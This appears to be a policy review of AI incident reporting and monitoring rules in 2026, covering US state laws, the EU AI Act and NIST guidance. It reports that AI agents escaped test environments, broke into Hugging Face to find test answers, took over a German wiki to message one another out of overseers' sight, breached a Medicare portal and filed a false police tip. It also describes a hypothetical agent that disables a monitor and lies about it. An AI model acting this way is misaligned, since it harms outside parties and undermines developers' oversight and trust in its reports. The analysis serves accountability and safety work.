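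Only the deception category can apply before anyone is hurt, and it requires all of these conditions together:

- the model uses deceptive techniques
- it uses them against its developer
- it does so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring
- this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour
- the manner of the deception demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk"

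If a company's coding agent switched off a monitoring tool during internal use and then falsely reported that the tool was running, the first four conditions would probably be met. But the company could reasonably conclude that one disabled tool does not demonstrate a greater risk of mass casualties, and not file a report. Arnold and Llerena consider this last condition the hardest to satisfy. They doubt that even the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, met it.

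SB 53's whistleblower rules use a wider definition of "critical safety incident" that includes theft of model weights leading only to property damage. The rules protect employees who work on the risk of such incidents if they tell the Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Employees can therefore report a danger before there is an incident the company must report.

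### Choices behind a reporting system

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power, healthcare and rail, and identifies seven choices that the designers of any reporting system have to make.

| Choice | Options | The state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning from incidents, or holding companies accountable | Some of both |
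| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, employees, users or victims, to a regulator or another body | Developers must report to a state agency, and the public may |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety and some security incidents |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, exposure to it, near miss or harm | Mostly harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for developers |
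| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Known to the state, withheld from the public |
| What follows | Sharing, disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Official review, optional sharing and a yearly summary |

The choice of goal affects most of the other design choices. A company is less likely to volunteer its mistakes to an agency that can punish it, so reporting systems built for learning usually include some protection for those who report. Wei and Heim describe the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the American aviation regulator handed to NASA because NASA does not regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and the regulator generally cannot use the reports for enforcement. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

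A railway system on the same model, also run by NASA, attracted only 23 of about 800 companies. Wei and Heim think an AI system might also attract few companies, because developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information. Mandatory reporting avoids this problem for the events it covers. One study found that mandatory reporting of data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by about 10%. Wei and Heim suggest that different goals may need separate reporting systems. The states have created only one channel for reporting incidents, and its definition of an incident excludes nearly all near misses.

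### Narrow or wide triggers

Narrow reporting triggers keep the burden low for companies and officials. Compulsory reporting in other industries also usually focuses on serious harm. Wei and Heim warn that a low threshold can flood a system with reports of little use. In one hospital study they cite, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none.

The same figures support wider triggers, because most of the information about what might go wrong comes from events that hurt nobody. Arnold and Llerena argue that a government will hear about a disaster with mass casualties anyway, so requiring a company to report one adds little. They also point out that the deception category reverses the intended order. A report is meant to start an investigation, but a company often has to investigate before it can tell whether a model deceived anyone or whether catastrophic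 risk has increased.

Vague conditions also make it easier to avoid reporting. Wei and Heim cite American carmakers, who exploited unclear rules on safety defects by denying that faults were related to safety. One manufacturer later recalled cars for those same faults. Several states once exempted breaches of encrypted data from notification, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole saw about 13% fewer consumer complaints about breaches.

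Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report model theft and loss of control even when no harm results, along with unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or failed safeguards. Companies could report less urgent events periodically, with some of the information anonymised and combined. Periodic reporting addresses much of the concern about the volume of reports. That concern is weakest for stolen weights, since thefts should be rare and are easier to define than deception. Near misses involving AI agents may be far more common, so a periodic report seems more practical for them than a 72-hour deadline.

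Changing the triggers will probably take new legislation. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but this review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident. New York's office can add reporting requirements by regulation, but the statute defines the incidents.

### Federal action on the state laws

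Federal action has threatened the state laws but has not displaced them. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for federal legislation to override many of them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. SB 53 still applies unless federal law pre-empts it or it strictly conflicts with the terms of a developer's contract with a federal government entity.

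When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026, he said that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass anything similar, Capitol News Illinois reported. Public.Law's copy of New York's law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, still gave 1 January 2027 as the effective date when checked in late October 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine regards the three laws as a de facto national standard for now, because frontier developers operate in those states as well as across the country.

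The laws also let each state recognise a federal law or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as its own. A developer that declares that it intends to follow the recognised federal rules, and does so, then also complies with the state's reporting rules. New York would still require copies of the reports. The engrossed Illinois bill would recognise only federal rules that also require independent audits.

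### NIST's voluntary guidance

Federal guidance on monitoring comes mainly from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, and is voluntary. But the state laws require large developers to describe in their frameworks how they incorporate national standards, and a developer that commits to NIST's methods in its framework can face a penalty for not following them.

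NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, recommends that organisations monitor how an AI system functions and behaves in use, and that they tell affected people about incidents and errors. It also recommends having a plan for collecting feedback, hearing appeals, responding to incidents, managing changes and withdrawing the system. A companion profile for generative AI, published in July 2024, recommends monitoring for specific dangers, such as false statements and help with weapons or cyberattacks, and checking after each incident whether the response worked.

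A separate draft, NIST AI 800-1, covers misuse of powerful general-purpose models. One of its objectives is that developers collect and respond to information about misuse after release. NIST published a second draft in January 2025, and it is unclear whether a final version has followed.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), or NIST AI 800-4, examines why such advice is hard to follow. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by theme, and the team classified excerpts from the papers in the same way. The report records experts' views, but does not test monitoring methods or measure how common the problems are.

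Rao and colleagues distinguish six kinds of monitoring:

| Kind | What it checks | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Reliable correct answers to compare outputs with are often missing |
| Operational | Whether the service runs consistently | Logs are scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Surveys are easy to ignore, and unhappy users are likelier to answer |
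| Security | Whether the system is open to attack or misuse | A model may behave differently when it detects monitoring |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and rules | Many organisations do not look for breaches of their terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Harm spread over thousands of people may not show up in any one case |

Some barriers affect all six. Trusted standards are lacking, and a measure that works for one application may not work for another. Each company in the supply chain sees only part of what happens, and sharing more can expose users' private data or trade secrets. Monitoring costs money and needs scarce specialists, while competition pushes companies to release models quickly.

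The experts did not agree on who should do the monitoring or fix the problems it finds. One participant asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" They were also unsure whether the amount of monitoring should depend on the level of risk or the use, and whether a minor AI feature in an ordinary commercial product needs monitoring at all.

Timing is equally unsettled. Participants asked whether "continuous" monitoring must be literally continuous, and whether a fixed schedule or particular events should prompt a new evaluation. The state laws use both approaches, requiring a yearly review of the framework and new disclosures when a model is substantially modified. The literature that Rao and colleagues reviewed also leaves open when a developer may stop re-evaluating a model, for example after withdrawing it or once more powerful models are in use.

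## What happened in practice in 2026

### Monitoring public use

Chatbot developers store far more conversations than their staff could read, so they use models to sort them. Anthropic described its method, Clio, in December 2024. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model writes a description of each group. Analysts see only groups that include enough different users and have been checked again for identifying details. Anthropic ran Clio on a million conversations. It also used Clio to find a network of accounts producing search-engine spam, although the individual conversations did not necessarily break its rules.

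Companies investigate suspected attackers and publish some of the results. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, succeeding in a few cases. Anthropic said Claude had done 80% to 90% of the work. The company noticed the campaign in mid-September and spent about ten days mapping it, banning accounts and warning victims. Such reports show that monitoring can interrupt real attacks, but not how much misuse goes unnoticed.

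Monitoring has also led developers to revise safeguards after release. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That month it updated ChatGPT's main model with advice from mental health specialists. By OpenAI's own measure, the update cut unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%.

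All of this requires a company to process what people tell a chatbot in private. Stein and Dunlop's warning about surveillance concerned governments, but a company that stores and sorts conversations holds the same material, and a government might demand it. Grouping conversations protects users from curious analysts, but the company still has the stored text, and staff who investigate an attacker need to see that person's actual requests.

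Stronger privacy protection also makes some dangers harder to detect. A method that hides small groups will miss a single person asking for help with a pathogen, so developers still need automatic filters for the most serious risks. A reasonable compromise is to use grouped data for general trends and let staff read individual conversations only after a specific warning sign.

The AI Office encouraged this kind of analysis at a meeting with signatories of the EU's Code of Practice on 17 July 2026. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, officials said that data on how a released model is used can support post-market monitoring, add to the results of pre-release tests and help in assessing systemic risk.

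### The Hugging Face breach

Four days later, OpenAI disclosed an incident that no analysis of public conversations could have revealed. During internal tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks, its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. They were looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of these dates:

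| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, makes repairs and later resumes the tests |
| 10 to 12 July | Agents obtain Hugging Face credentials, enter its servers and extend their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack, without knowing whose agents were responsible |
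| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI notifies Hugging Face and discloses its involvement publicly |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report; METR and Redwood Research publish an independent one |

The agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face. OpenAI said the breach did not affect its customers' data or services. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that the company had never intended to release. A separate model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part and copied some of Hugging Face's private evaluation data into a public dataset.

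OpenAI had switched off its usual cyber safeguards for the test to measure the models' full abilities, according to its first disclosure (OpenAI, 2026). That was a defensible way to measure capability, but the company also left a gap in its monitoring by not running its automatic monitors on these tests. The monitors read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and OpenAI already used them in many training runs and most internal use of coding agents.

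In August OpenAI estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is probably optimistic, since the company had improved the system's ability to detect such behaviour by studying this incident. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, written for the German think tank cep, Küsters makes the related objection that a monitor may detect trouble in one record of a model's work, but an operational system has to raise useful alarms across millions of them.

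Earlier warnings had also failed to reach the right people. The staff who responded to the outage in July did not know the significance of what another team had seen in May. O'Brien and colleagues' plans for triggers and decision-making authority address this problem. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring when models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools during tests or reinforcement learning. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

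These agents were not talking to customers, so privacy was no obstacle to monitoring them. The breach is therefore a strong reason to extend monitoring to internal use, even if one accepts limits on monitoring the public.

### Did OpenAI have to report it?

Foo (2026) reported for Reuters that both OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed the European Commission by 31 July. Anthropic had disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. If the Code's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches applied to the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's first report would have been due by 25 July. The officials' confirmation on 31 July does not show whether OpenAI met that deadline.

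Soon after the first disclosure, Arnold and Llerena concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report under any of the three US state laws. Nobody had been hurt, so the breach could qualify only as a case of a model deceiving its developer. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which might count as deception. But they might also have used every means available without trying to hide anything.

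It was easier to meet the condition that deception occur outside a test designed to elicit it, because OpenAI was testing for skill at cyberattacks in a closed environment and had not designed the test to provoke an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena doubted that there was "materially increased catastrophic risk" because the financial harm was limited and no one was injured.

OpenAI's later statements weaken that last argument somewhat. In August it called the breach a "warning shot" showing that models could now escape human control. A regulator could cite this as evidence of increased catastrophic risk. The company could answer that a general warning about current models does not show that this particular deception increased the risk of a catastrophe on the scale the laws describe. Both readings are plausible, so increased catastrophic risk is a poor test for a reporting duty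 meant to operate within days.

The dispute over the EU's AI Act concerns internal testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development of models that a company has not put on the market or into service. The exemption does not cover real-world testing, but MLex (2026) found lawyers and lawmakers unsure how it applies to a model that escapes a closed test and reaches real systems. Küsters thinks the exemption probably puts the Hugging Face breach outside the reporting rules. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, disagree with Küsters about this breach but warn that future incidents may not be reportable.

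A model may also fall under the law without being released. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is exempt. The Commission told MLex that internal use might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would decide case by case. It gave Soares (2026) a broader answer, reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that developers' duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement.

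Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares there was no clear consensus. The AI Act is product legislation, built around when a product goes on the market. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate it, said the Commission's case-by-case approach did not give companies enough legal certainty. He thinks the EU should change the law if the exemption does cover escaped models.

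The argument for a duty to report seems stronger here than for a fully contained test, because the agents attacked an outside company's working servers and the unreleased prototype did not act alone. Those facts may not be present next time. If the exemption were read to excuse every escape of an unreleased model, regulators would have the least information about systems that are often more capable and less restricted than those the public uses. Because OpenAI cooperated voluntarily, regulators heard about this breach without first having to settle whether OpenAI had to report it.

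### Slower disclosures

OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach within two days of its own alert. Other disclosures in 2026 took much longer. In the spring, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it for about two months to pass messages to one another, leaving roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI publicly confirmed it on 5 September. Its leadership had known for weeks, according to Reuters reporting cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report but would not say when the report arrived.

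Part of the difficulty was that OpenAI treated the Hugging Face breach as a security incident, which has an established procedure, but treated the wiki incident as misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers had not intended (The Next Web, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*). OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, and promised to publish a framework (Euronews, 2026). The Code's deadlines depend on the type of harm, and occupying a wiki without stealing anything does not clearly match any of the types it lists.

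The lack of a standard does not explain every delay. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not learn of it until September. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In July Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the submission, a delay the police also called unacceptable.

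Neither case clearly meets the American definition of a critical safety incident. No one died or was injured, and a false tip to the police does not deceive the model's developer. But both cases exposed monitoring failures. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the American laws would not have covered the German wiki case either. He wants states to expand their laws so that the public learns of such events no matter which company is responsible.

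Companies may not comply even with a clear duty. In May, models from OpenAI left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a library of software packages. Soares writes that the European Commission has admitted OpenAI did not submit the report required by the AI Act. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that in late November companies were still largely deciding for themselves how, when and what to report.

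### METR's review of Anthropic

An incident report covers one failure, but in a risk report a developer has to justify the broader claim that its models are safe enough overall. On 20 October 2026, METR published its review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR assessed the arguments in Anthropic's risk report and considered examples left out of the public version.

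METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. A more capable successor could therefore invalidate the conclusion, even if the safeguards worked as well as before.

The review found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed. The withheld examples also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the published report would therefore have formed too favourable a view. This supports giving auditors unredacted documents, as Illinois will do, but it also suggests that auditors need to test whether the monitoring works.

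### The AI Office begins enforcement

New procedural rules came into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. They cover how companies give access to models during evaluations and how the Commission chooses independent experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The questions included how companies secure their models, let outsiders test them and monitor them after release. The Office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on other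 developers' models.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Office has three escalating powers. It can request information, conduct its own evaluation of a model, and request measures to reduce the model's risks.

Experts disagree about how effective this last power is. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex that the AI Office could not restrict models from the European market and that fines were its strongest enforcement tool. Soares reports that the office can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The threat of a fine gives such a request much of its force, so the two accounts differ less than they appear to.

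Withdrawing the prototype would achieve little in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI had already deactivated it and restricted access to it. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a company can shut down one model and simply use another. He suggested that regulators might restrict models' internet access until the company has fixed the safety problems. This would address how a developer runs its tests, which carries over from one model to the next.

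In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests about the summer's incidents because it found the documents they had handed over voluntarily insufficient, according to Euronews reporting summarised by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The European Commission also called a special meeting of its scientific advisers on 9 October, where they discussed losses of control and whether models were becoming harder to monitor, according to its page about the panel.

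In November, the Commission asked both companies for more information on how many incidents had happened, where the EU had been affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safeguards, Uuk reports. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor. The answers could help the Commission judge whether a company had revised its view of risk after an incident, as well as whether it had filed a form on time.

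By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open proceedings that month or in January, according to Bloomberg's sources, as reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, the Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The research exemption may be an obstacle, but Bloomberg's sources said the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. On that theory, the Commission would examine what the companies had done to foresee and prevent an escape, as well as what they reported afterwards.
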